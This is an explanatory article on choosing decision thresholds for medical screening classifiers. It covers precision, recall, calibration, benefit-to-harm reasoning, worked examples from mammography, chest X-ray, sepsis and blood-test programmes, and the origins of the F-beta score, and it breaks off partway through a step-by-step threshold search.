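# Choosing a decision threshold for medical screening classifiers: precision, recall and the F-beta score

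## What a decision threshold does to a classifier's output

Medical screening, such as mammography for breast cancer, looks for a disease in people who have no symptoms so that doctors can treat it early. A screening classifier is a program that takes data on one patient, such as an X-ray image, and returns a numerical score that is higher when disease is more likely. To decide whom to call back for further tests, a clinic also needs a decision threshold. The program flags every patient who scores at or above it. Medical papers often call the chosen threshold the "operating point".

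Lowering the threshold flags more of the people who have the disease, but also more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse. A common way to choose a threshold is to try many on patients with known diagnoses and keep the one with the highest F-beta score, which combines precision and recall into a single number.

Most classifiers compute the score in two steps. First, they combine the patient's data into one number, z. A logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, while a neural network passes an image through many layers of such sums. Second, they convert z to a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so that z = 0 becomes 0.5 and a large positive z comes close to 1. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores fit the known diagnoses of a large set of patients.

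### Four outcomes

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and flags everyone who scores 0.10 or more. Each person then falls into one of four cells:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 (true positives, TP) | 175 (false positives, FP) | 250 |
| Not flagged | 25 (false negatives, FN) | 9,725 (true negatives, TN) | 9,750 |
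| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- Prevalence is the share of the screened population that has the disease: 100 / 10,000 = 0.01.
- Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 75 / 100 = 0.75.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag: TN / (TN + FP) = 9,725 / 9,900 = 0.982.
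- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the disease: TP / (TP + FP) = 75 / 250 = 0.30.

The call-back rate, the share of screened people whom the clinic asks to return, is 250 / 10,000, or 2.5%. Accuracy, the share of people the program classifies correctly, is a bad guide when a condition is rare, as it is here, and Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues warn against relying on it in such cases in *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*. The program above is 98.0% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.0% accurate and find no disease.

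Recall and specificity are calculated among patients grouped by their true condition, which nobody knows on the day of the test, whereas precision is calculated among flagged patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, therefore consider precision more relevant in the clinic. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women awaiting surgery, a threshold of 0.10 gave 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives, for a recall of 0.95, a specificity of 0.64 and a precision of 0.72. ADNEX flags a much larger share of patients without cancer than the imaginary screening program does, but its flags are right more than twice as often because about half of these women had cancer, compared with one in a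 hundred people in the screening program.

### Moving the threshold

Here is the same program, with the same 10,000 people and the same scores, at five thresholds:

| Threshold | Flagged | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.998 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.991 |
| 0.10 | 250 | 75 | 175 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.982 |
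| 0.05 | 400 | 85 | 315 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.968 |
| 0.02 | 700 | 94 | 606 | 6 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.939 |

Lowering the threshold never removes a flag, so recall can only rise or stay level, and specificity can only fall or stay level. Precision usually falls too, but it rises slightly when the next person flagged has the disease.

Changing the threshold does not change the model or how its scores rank the 10,000 people. The usual measure of the quality of that ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so the choice of threshold does not affect it.

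AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against 1 − specificity, with one point for every possible threshold. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, also with one point per threshold. Each curve shows every trade-off that the model offers on these patients, and choosing a threshold means picking one point. Reaching a point off the curve requires a better model or, for some points, choosing at random between two thresholds.

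The same change in threshold can look very different on the two curves. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.02 finds 19 more cases and adds 431 false alarms. On the ROC curve, the false positive rate rises only slightly, from 0.018 to 0.061. On the precision-recall curve, precision drops by more than half. Kocak and colleagues conclude that the AUROC can mislead when disease is rare, because the many true negatives keep it high. They prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, where a model with no skill scores only as high as the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues disagree that the AUROC is misleading. They argue that it measures only ranking, whereas the precision-recall area mixes ranking with prevalence and ignores true negatives, which matter in medicine. This disagreement is less important for choosing a threshold, since both areas average over many thresholds that no programme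 would use. Van Calster and colleagues also object that neither curve makes the thresholds easy to see, and they suggest plotting recall, precision and other measures directly against the threshold.

### What the number 0.10 means

A score is not necessarily a probability. Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the patients who score 0.10 have the disease. The imaginary program's scores roughly match in the two ranges checked here. Of the 100 people who score between 0.10 and 0.20, 15 (15%) have the disease, and of the 300 who score between 0.02 and 0.05, 9 (3%) do.

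Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 on the 894 women, but the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its estimates, so a woman with a score of 0.10 typically had a risk above 10%. In an extreme example from Van Calster and colleagues, dividing every ADNEX score by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same, but no woman would then reach the 0.10 threshold for advanced surgery, even if she almost certainly had cancer. A threshold therefore applies only to one scale of scores. A value of 0.10 corresponds to a one-in-ten risk only if the scores are calibrated. Otherwise it is just a cutoff in the ranking, and labelled patient data are needed to find out which errors it produces.

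### Training, validation and test sets

Developers use three separate groups of labelled patients. They fit the model's weights on the training set, choose the threshold on the validation set, and measure how the model and threshold perform together on the test set, which plays no part in the first two steps. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, warns against ever training a classifier and tuning its threshold on the same data, because a model's scores tend to look better on patients it was trained on.

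Machine-learning papers use "validation set" for what medical device regulators call the tuning set. Regulators use "validation" for the proof that a finished product works, and according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges that AI developers use the term differently. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) divides development data into "training" and "tuning" sets and asks manufacturers to keep test data entirely out of development, generally by drawing it from different hospitals. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists "training, tuning and validation" data.

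### The default of 0.5

Many classifiers come with a default threshold that nobody chose for the task. In scikit-learn, the standard prediction command flags a case when its estimated probability is above 0.5 or, for models that return a raw score like z, when that score is above 0. The library's developers separate estimating a probability from deciding how to act on it, just as estimating the chance of rain is a different problem from deciding whether to take an umbrella.

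A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest total errors if the scores are calibrated. In the table above, it produces 90 errors, against 200 at a threshold of 0.10. But 70 of those 90 are people with the disease whom the programme sends home. Minimising total errors treats a missed disease and a needless call-back as equally bad, which is a medical judgement, and an unusual one in screening.

The same default is harder to see in language models, because they return words. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller and a larger version of both Gemma 3, a Google model that accepts images and text, and MedGemma, its medical counterpart. They showed the models chest X-rays and images of skin, retinas and tissue samples from six medical collections, and asked whether a given finding was present, yes or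 no.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. The researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to compute score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)). If "yes" gets 0.06 and "no" gets 0.74, the score is 0.06 / 0.80 = 0.075. A model that always writes its most probable token answers "yes" exactly when this score exceeds 0.5, so using its written answer means using a threshold of 0.5. For each finding, the researchers then chose the new threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on a validation set, and measured the result on a separate test set.

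For CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays that MedGemma's developers had not trained on, the validation set held 234 images and the test set 668, with the majority vote of five radiologists as the truth. The larger MedGemma model gave these results:

| Finding | AUROC | Sensitivity / specificity at 0.5 | New threshold | Sensitivity / specificity at new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 0.921 | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.945 / 0.696 |
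| Pleural Effusion | 0.902 | 0.700 / 0.900 | 0.072 | 0.850 / 0.792 |
| Support Devices | 0.855 | 0.994 / 0.108 | 0.899 | 0.740 / 0.819 |

For "No Finding", the positive class is a normal X-ray. A sensitivity of 0 means that the model never labelled an image normal, although its scores separated normal from abnormal images very well. Its labels alone would have suggested that it could not do the task. With the new threshold, the model correctly labels 94.5% of the normal images, but it also labels about 30% of the abnormal ones as normal, which no hospital would accept from a tool meant to clear healthy patients. A rule that weighs sensitivity and specificity equally was unlikely to give a clinically sensible threshold, but a stricter one could be applied to the same scores.

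Pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, is a more typical case. Out of every 100 patients who have it, the adjusted threshold finds 15 more, and out of every 100 who do not, it raises about 11 more false alarms. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the default threshold was too low. The model labeled nearly every image positive, so the threshold had to go up. Of the 13 findings for which the researchers could set a threshold, 11 had a best value below 0.5. They could not set one for a fourteenth, fracture, because it had no positive case among the 234 validation images. With so few images, a threshold like 0.005 is a rough estimate, but the jump from 0 to 0.945 on separate test images is too large to be due to chance.

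A new threshold cannot fix a model that ranks patients badly. On G1020, a collection of retinal photographs for detecting glaucoma, the same model had an average AUROC of 0.494, about the same as guessing, so every threshold would be about equally useless. The yes/no score also requires access to token probabilities, which commercial services may not provide. Asking the model to write down a probability instead gave a lower average AUROC on CheXpert, 0.743 against 0.819 for the yes/no score.

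Written probabilities did much better in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which used text alone. It built on a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, assessed written descriptions of patients. The service sent only 48% of the emergencies to an emergency department, along with about 10% of the patients who did not need to go. Yamin and colleagues gave 576 of the same cases, 64 of them emergencies, to several models, and asked each for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked the cases almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99. Without instructions about priorities, the models other than GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health, recommended emergency care for 94 to 100% of emergencies and 12 to 28% of the other patients.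 The models ranked the cases similarly, but their recommendations reflected quite different hidden thresholds.

Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Yamin and colleagues note that a threshold chosen on locally reviewed cases can compensate for this, as long as the model still ranks cases well. A different threshold would not have fixed all of ChatGPT Health's shortfall, because changing the threshold only moves a model along its curve. ChatGPT Health's results lay below the curve given by GPT-5-mini's probabilities, meaning it caught fewer emergencies than those probabilities allowed at the same false alarm rate.

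## When a screening programme should favour recall and when precision

The imaginary programme of 10,000 people could use a threshold of 0.50, which finds 30 of the 100 cases and raises 20 false alarms, or 0.02, which finds 94 cases and raises 606 false alarms. The better choice depends on how much good it does to catch a case and how much harm a false alarm does, so it can't be made from the scores alone. Once someone has set a ratio between that benefit and harm, the threshold can be calculated.

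### Deriving the threshold from the two errors

Take one patient whose probability of disease is p. If she has the disease, flagging her brings some benefit over leaving her alone, such as earlier treatment. If she does not, flagging her brings some harm: worry, cost and the risks of the follow-up test. Flagging is worthwhile on average when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

Rearranging gives p / (1 − p) > harm / benefit, and solving for p gives the threshold t:

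t = harm / (harm + benefit)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so neither has to be measured in absolute units. If catching a case does 9 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is t = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. The formula applies directly only to calibrated scores, because p has to be a real probability.

Van Calster and colleagues apply this reasoning to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold of 10% means performing advanced surgery on up to 9 women with benign tumours for each woman with a malignant one. When researchers asked clinicians from different countries what threshold they would accept, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer at 5% and up to 1.5 at 40%, an almost thirteenfold difference among clinicians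 considering the same model and the same kind of patient.

The figure of 9 describes the patient exactly at the threshold. The average flagged patient is at much higher risk: at 10%, ADNEX produced only 0.4 false positives per cancer. Anyone who sets a threshold by looking at precision can easily confuse the two. The screening example shows how, if one counts only the people whom each lower threshold adds:

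| Lowering the threshold | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.50 to 0.20 | 30 | 70 | 2.3 |
| From 0.20 to 0.10 | 15 | 85 | 5.7 |
| From 0.10 to 0.05 | 10 | 140 | 14 |
| From 0.05 to 0.02 | 9 | 291 | 32 |

A programme that accepts 9 false alarms per case should stop at 0.10. At 0.05 its precision would still be 0.21, fewer than 4 false alarms per case, which looks well within its limit. But the last 150 people it flagged would have cost 14 false alarms for each case found. (Adding up benefits and harms over all patients in this way gives a measure called net benefit.)

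The same reasoning shows the trade-off implicit in the rule that Wienholt and colleagues used for chest X-rays, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. In the screening example, finding one more of the 100 cases adds 1/100 to that sum, and one more false alarm among the 9,900 healthy people subtracts 1/9,900. One case therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms. If the disease were ten times as common, one case would count as much as only 9, even if the disease and its treatment were the same. Van Calster and colleagues point out that this rule implicitly sets the threshold at the prevalence, and they reject it as detached from how clinicians decide.

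### Why rare disease makes precision hard

Suppose a disease affects 0.5% of the people screened, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Of 10,000 people, 50 have the disease and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,950 healthy people, which is 995. Precision is 45 / 1,040, or about 4%. In a clinic where half the patients had the disease, the same test would have a precision of 90%.

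Raising sensitivity to 100%, so that the test found all 50 cases, would increase precision only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Specificity affects precision far more, because healthy people outnumber the sick by 199 to 1. Raising specificity to 98.5% cuts the false alarms to 149 and increases precision to 23%. A precision of 50% requires a specificity of about 99.55%.

Whether a precision of 4% is acceptable depends on what a false alarm leads to. At that precision, there are 24 false alarms for each case detected. A programme might accept this if a false alarm meant a second look at an image, but would not if it meant surgery.

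### What moves the balance

The benefit in the formula is how much early treatment improves the outcome, not how dangerous the disease is. If a cancer is deadly but treatment works no better early than late, the benefit of flagging is zero, t is 1, and the programme should flag nobody. If an infection can kill within days but responds to prompt antibiotics, the benefit is large and t is low.

The harm of a false positive depends on the follow-up, which may be an extra X-ray view, a biopsy, or a whole-body search for a tumour that is not there.

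A second check can remove many of the false alarms that a low threshold produces. Suppose the hypothetical programme uses a threshold of 0.02, and a radiologist reviews the 700 flagged images, keeping 90% of the true cases and dismissing 90% of the false alarms. The clinic would call back about 146 people, of whom 85 have the disease. Using the classifier alone at 0.05 would find the same 85, but with 315 false alarms instead of 61. This calculation optimistically assumes that the radiologist does not struggle with the same images as the classifier.

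When screening is repeated, a slow-growing tumour missed this year may still be treatable next year, which makes a miss less harmful. False alarms also accumulate over repeated rounds. At the example's specificity of 0.982, a healthy person who attends ten rounds has about a 17% chance of at least one false alarm, if the rounds are independent.

Clinics have a limited number of appointments, so a false alarm may take a slot from someone who is ill. Any estimate of the harm from false alarms should include that loss too.

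### From sorting normal images to searching for hidden cancers

A common rule of thumb is that screening tests should favour recall. For example, Tustumi (2022) argues in *Choosing the most appropriate cut-point for continuous variables* that a marker used to screen for colorectal cancer should have high sensitivity, even with many false positives, while a test that leads to risky treatment should have high specificity. Current programmes follow this rule in some places and do the opposite in others.

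The rule works best for programs that sort out normal images. By default, a radiologist reads every image, and the program is meant to remove those that nobody needs to read. A flag only sends the image to the reader who would have seen it anyway, so it adds no work, whereas a miss may mean that no human looks at the image at all. Van Calster and colleagues note that when the default is to intervene, sensible thresholds often lie below the prevalence.

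Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, combined 11 studies of programs that classify chest X-rays autonomously and estimated a sensitivity of 97.8%. Their specificity estimate of 94.8% is too uncertain to be much use, with a confidence interval from 53.0% to 99.7%. In one of the largest studies, from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, the program labelled 71.5% of 1.3 million X-rays normal. Of those, 749 were actually abnormal, which is about one in 1,250 and 3.8% of all the abnormal images. Only 5% of the images left for radiologists were abnormal, but this low precision hardly matters when the program is used to rule out normal X-rays.

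The share of images cleared can mislead, though. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, the program cleared 99.8%, including 1,011 of the 3,033 abnormal ones. A hospital choosing a program by saved reading time would have picked the one that missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. The evidence is too thin to support Vasilev and colleagues' conclusion that these systems are ready for clinical practice. They rated five of their 11 studies at high risk of bias, and only two of the 11 were prospective. The best large result, 99.9% sensitivity with no false alarms, came from Vasilev's own group.

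Programs that look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, also work without a human reader and refer flagged patients to an eye specialist. The review *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* describes an early system with 96.8% sensitivity and only 59.4% specificity, which its evaluators still projected would halve the work of human graders. Developers have not maximised recall, however. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*, gives 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity for IDx-DR, the first such device that US regulators approved, and 96% and 88% for its competitor EyeArt. If one diabetic patient in ten had the disease, about half of the patients IDx-DR flagged would have it.

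Mammography screening can use one threshold for sending images to a second reader and another for calling a woman back. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read the images, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. A score above the AI's threshold added a few minutes of a second radiologist's time, and the radiologists still decided whom to call back.

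Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Based on these figures, the clinics called back about 2% of women in each group, and about 30% of those called back in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25% in the other group. Earlier results, summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed a 44% cut in reading work. So a low threshold for a second reading was compatible with a strict standard for calling women back.

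The trial's main measure was interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse, but it does not establish that AI was better. Based on Gommers and colleagues' figures, AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The higher sensitivity therefore came mostly from finding cancers that would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused trouble, and flagging those had no benefit. The gain was in invasive cancers, not in those still confined to where they began, which makes it more likely that finding them early helped.

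In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, the AI program applied two very different thresholds to one score. It labelled 56.7% of 461,818 examinations normal. At a much higher threshold, a "safety net" prompted radiologists to look again at highly suspicious images. In the group that used AI, radiologists saw this prompt for 0.9% of examinations and accepted it about half the time. The accepted prompts led to 541 call-backs, of which 204 found cancer. Radiologists also called back 1,905 women whose images the program had labelled normal, and found 20 cancers.

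### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals also screen inpatients for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. The best-known program comes from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. An early version performed badly in a 2021 evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, with an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%, according to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Researchers had used at least three thresholds for this version (5, 6 and 8 on its 100-point scale), according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, but it ranked patients too poorly for any threshold to work well.

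Epic released a new model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own patients. To compare them, the researchers picked the threshold at each site that found 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Threshold | AUROC | Patients flagged (approximate) | Precision |
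|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 19% | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 29 | 0.85 | 15% | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 8% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 5% | 20% |

A single recall target gave thresholds from 14 to 37 and between 3 and 7 false alarms per case. Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed recall targets because they sound like medical judgements but leave the number of false alarms per case to chance. At the same 60% recall, the old model's precision was between 7% and 14%, so the new model roughly doubled precision.

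These figures count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it silently on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. Counted by patient, sensitivity was 62% and precision was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they judged the score at every hour by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy, lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53 because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

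A hospital can tolerate false alarms from a sepsis alert because the follow-up is a bedside check and delay is dangerous. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which an alert, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital (24.1 out of 28, against 22.5). In a Thai trial, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. Both results support a fairly low threshold, but neither trial compared thresholds, and the pharmacist's message may explain some of the improvement in the first.

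### Blood tests for many cancers

Blood tests that look for signs of many cancers at once favour precision most. Galleri, made by the US company GRAIL, looks for fragments of tumour DNA. The NHS-Galleri trial in England offered it each year for three years, on top of normal screening, to half of 142,250 volunteers aged 50 to 77. GRAIL (2026) reported that 0.91% of tests were positive, with a precision of 52.0% and a specificity of 99.55%. The trade-off was lower recall. The test found 30.7% of all cancers diagnosed within a year, and 54.7% of those in a group of 12 deadly types.

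There are good reasons for such a strict threshold. A person who feels well but tests positive faces a search for a tumour that could be almost anywhere, and the programme repeats the test every year. At mammography's specificity of 98.5%, false alarms would rise from about 450 to about 1,500 per 100,000 tests. A missed cancer also leaves the patient no worse off than without the test, unless the negative result leads her to ignore symptoms or skip other screening.

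The benefit side of the formula is less certain. The trial mainly aimed to reduce diagnoses at stage III or IV, the two most advanced, in the 12 cancer types, but the rate was 3% higher with the test, a difference well within chance. Stage IV diagnoses alone fell by 14%, with a confidence interval that only just excludes no effect. GRAIL argues that the test moved some cancers from stage IV to stage III and found others that would have turned up later in the comparison group. That is plausible, and the combined rate of stage III and IV diagnoses improved in the second and third years, but GRAIL sells the test and the trial missed the main goal set in advance. Until longer follow-up shows how much early detection helps, nobody can work out the right threshold from its consequences, and it would be hard to justify lowering the threshold just to find more cancers.

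Here are the four uses side by side, with the Emirati X-ray study standing for the programs that sort out normal images:

| Use | Threshold rule | Share flagged | Precision | Recall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Vasilev and colleagues) | Clear only images that look normal | 28.5% left for radiologists | 5% | 96.2% | 749 abnormal images cleared |
| Mammography (Gommers and colleagues) | Score sets one reader or two; readers call women back | About 2% called back | About 30% | 80.5% | Interval cancers no more than 20% worse |
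| Sepsis (Wong and colleagues) | Score that finds 60% of cases | About 5% to 19% | 13% to 26% | 60% | Faster antibiotics in trials of similar alerts |
| Many-cancer blood test (GRAIL) | Very high specificity | 0.91% of tests | 52% | 30.7% | No fall in stage III and IV cancers combined |

Tustumi's examples suggest that the choice between recall and precision depends on what happens after a flag and how much a patient gains if the flag is right, and little on whether the activity is called screening. The rule that screening should maximise recall fits only the X-rays, and even there, following it literally would mean clearing none of them, which would defeat the purpose.

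### Limited staff and imperfect follow-up

The formula treats patients one at a time and assumes that a flag leads to care. In practice, some flagged people never come, some unflagged people come anyway, and there may not be room for everyone. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, built a mathematical model of this situation. In their example, each of 100 people asks for an appointment with probability 0.1 if unflagged and 0.6 if flagged. Their risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the program ranks them perfectly, and the clinic gives its slots at random to those who ask. With 20 slots, the numbers work out as follows:

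| Share flagged | Expected requests | People who need care and get it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 14.0 |

Flagging 10% leaves slots empty. Flagging 20% fills them exactly, but flagging 30% does slightly better, because more high-risk people then compete for slots with the low-risk people who come unprompted. Beyond that, lower-risk flagged people start to take slots from higher-risk people. Chan and colleagues prove that the best threshold is always the lower of the one that just fills the slots and the one that gives the highest average need among the people who ask. If nobody comes without a flag, the best threshold is the one that just fills the slots.

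In this example, flagging too few people loses many more patients than flagging too many. With 40 slots, flagging 40% of people instead of the best 60% would lose 5 of 26 patients. With 10 slots, flagging 40% instead of the best 30% would lose hardly any. In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight New York hospitals, common thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best one achieved. The example comes from a model that counts only the ill people whom the clinic treats. It leaves out harms to healthy people, such as anxiety or a biopsy, so it favours more flags than a full accounting would. A threshold that was right with 40 free slots may be wrong with 10, even if the disease and the programme stay the same.

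Incomplete follow-up also lowers recall. In the imaginary programme, a threshold of 0.10 flags 75 of the 100 cases. If only 80% of flagged people attend, the clinic finds 60, the same as at a threshold of 0.20 with perfect attendance. Hospitals can measure the workload before they choose a threshold. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* plotted sensitivity against the alert rate in daily practice, separately for inpatients and outpatients, and picked thresholds from those curves.

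Clinicians also react to the absence of a flag. Some designers propose that a program should stay silent when it is likely to be wrong and let the doctor decide. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who read written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and chose treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician did three cases without AI, then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, with a message that the model was deferring to them. On the decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, the results were:

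| | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions brought false positives back to normal, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% without AI. They seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it meant no such thing. The effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before (2 percentage points instead of 13), though the study was too small to test that difference. The cases were online and involved no real patients, and the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no real system can do. Still, a programme that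 leaves uncertain patients unflagged should not assume that doctors will judge them as they would without AI.

### Who should set the balance

Van Calster and colleagues write that the weights can vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system, and they recommend agreeing on a range of thresholds with medical experts. Clinicians' thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery run from 5% to 40%, so a woman with a 20% risk of cancer would have advanced surgery under one surgeon and conservative surgery under another. In a decision like this, the surgeon can also tell the patient her risk and ask how she weighs a needless major operation against an inadequate one.

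A population screening programme fixes one threshold in advance for thousands of people, who can only accept or decline the invitation, so someone has to choose the threshold on their behalf. Clinicians know what follow-up involves and how well early treatment works, but they do not live with the anxiety of a false alarm. Payers know how many scans and staff they can fund, but they have an obvious interest in fewer flags. The most defensible arrangement is probably for clinicians and patient representatives to agree on how many false alarms are acceptable for each case found, and for the payer to state its capacity separately. If capacity then forces a higher threshold, everyone can see that the reason is money and how many more cases will be missed.

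The maker of the program is poorly placed to choose the threshold, since it knows neither the capacity nor the preferences involved. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to each health system. Galleri's threshold is built into the test, and some of the information needed to judge it is still missing. According to the trial's website, NHS-Galleri, researchers have yet to examine how anxious a positive result makes people, how the test affects NHS services and whether it is good value for money. For programs that clear normal X-rays with no human reader, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the UK has no framework for who is responsible for an error. A hospital should know that before it decides how many abnormal images it is willing to miss.

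## Choosing the threshold that maximises an F-beta score

Calculating a threshold as harm / (harm + benefit) requires an agreed ratio of benefit to harm and scores that are real probabilities, and developers often lack both. Searching for the threshold with the highest F-beta score requires neither. The developer picks beta, which sets how much recall matters relative to precision, and a program tries the possible thresholds on a validation set. The chosen threshold still implies a ratio of benefit to harm, but not the one that beta appears to set.

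### From document searches to classifiers

The F-beta score comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections. A search system, like a screening classifier, picks a few items out of a very large number, most of them irrelevant. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Information Retrieval*, wanted one number to rate such systems, and had published most of the theory in 1974. He started from what a user would prefer. He assumed, for example, that someone might give up one point of precision to gain a point of recall, but refuse to make the same trade again. To meet such conditions, he chose a weighted harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), which in today's notation is

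F = 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R), where α = 1 / (1 + b²)

and b is beta. Van Rijsbergen himself used E = 1 − F, so that lower was better. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace the modern version to a 1992 conference on extracting information from text. The name seems to have been an accident: someone took a different function called F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition. Health researchers adopted the measure much later.

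A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. If a programme screened 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and flagged everyone, recall would be 1 and precision 0.01. Their ordinary average would be 0.505, but their harmonic mean, F1 (the F-beta score with b = 1), would be only 0.02.

Writing precision and recall as counts gives a more convenient form:

F = (1 + b²) × TP / (b² × actual positives + flagged)

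At a threshold of 0.10, the imaginary programme from the first section flags 250 people and finds 75 of the 100 cases. Its F1 is 2 × 75 / (100 + 250) = 0.43, and its F2 is 5 × 75 / (400 + 250) = 0.58. The F-beta score equals precision when b = 0 and approaches recall as b grows.

### What beta means

Van Rijsbergen defined beta as the ratio of recall to precision at which a user values a small gain in either equally. (His book prints the ratio as precision over recall, but differentiating its formula gives recall over precision.) He also described beta more loosely, as characterising a user who "attaches ß times as much importance to recall as precision". With beta = 2, a user would value one more point of recall or precision equally at a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40. If recall and precision were equal, a point of recall would be worth beta² points of precision, which is 4 for F2.

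Choosing b = 2 does not mean that a missed case is two or four times as bad for patients as a false alarm, because a one-point change in precision does not correspond to a fixed number of false alarms.

### The search, step by step

1. Finish training the model, and use it to score every patient in the validation set.
2. Sort the patients from the highest score to the lowest.
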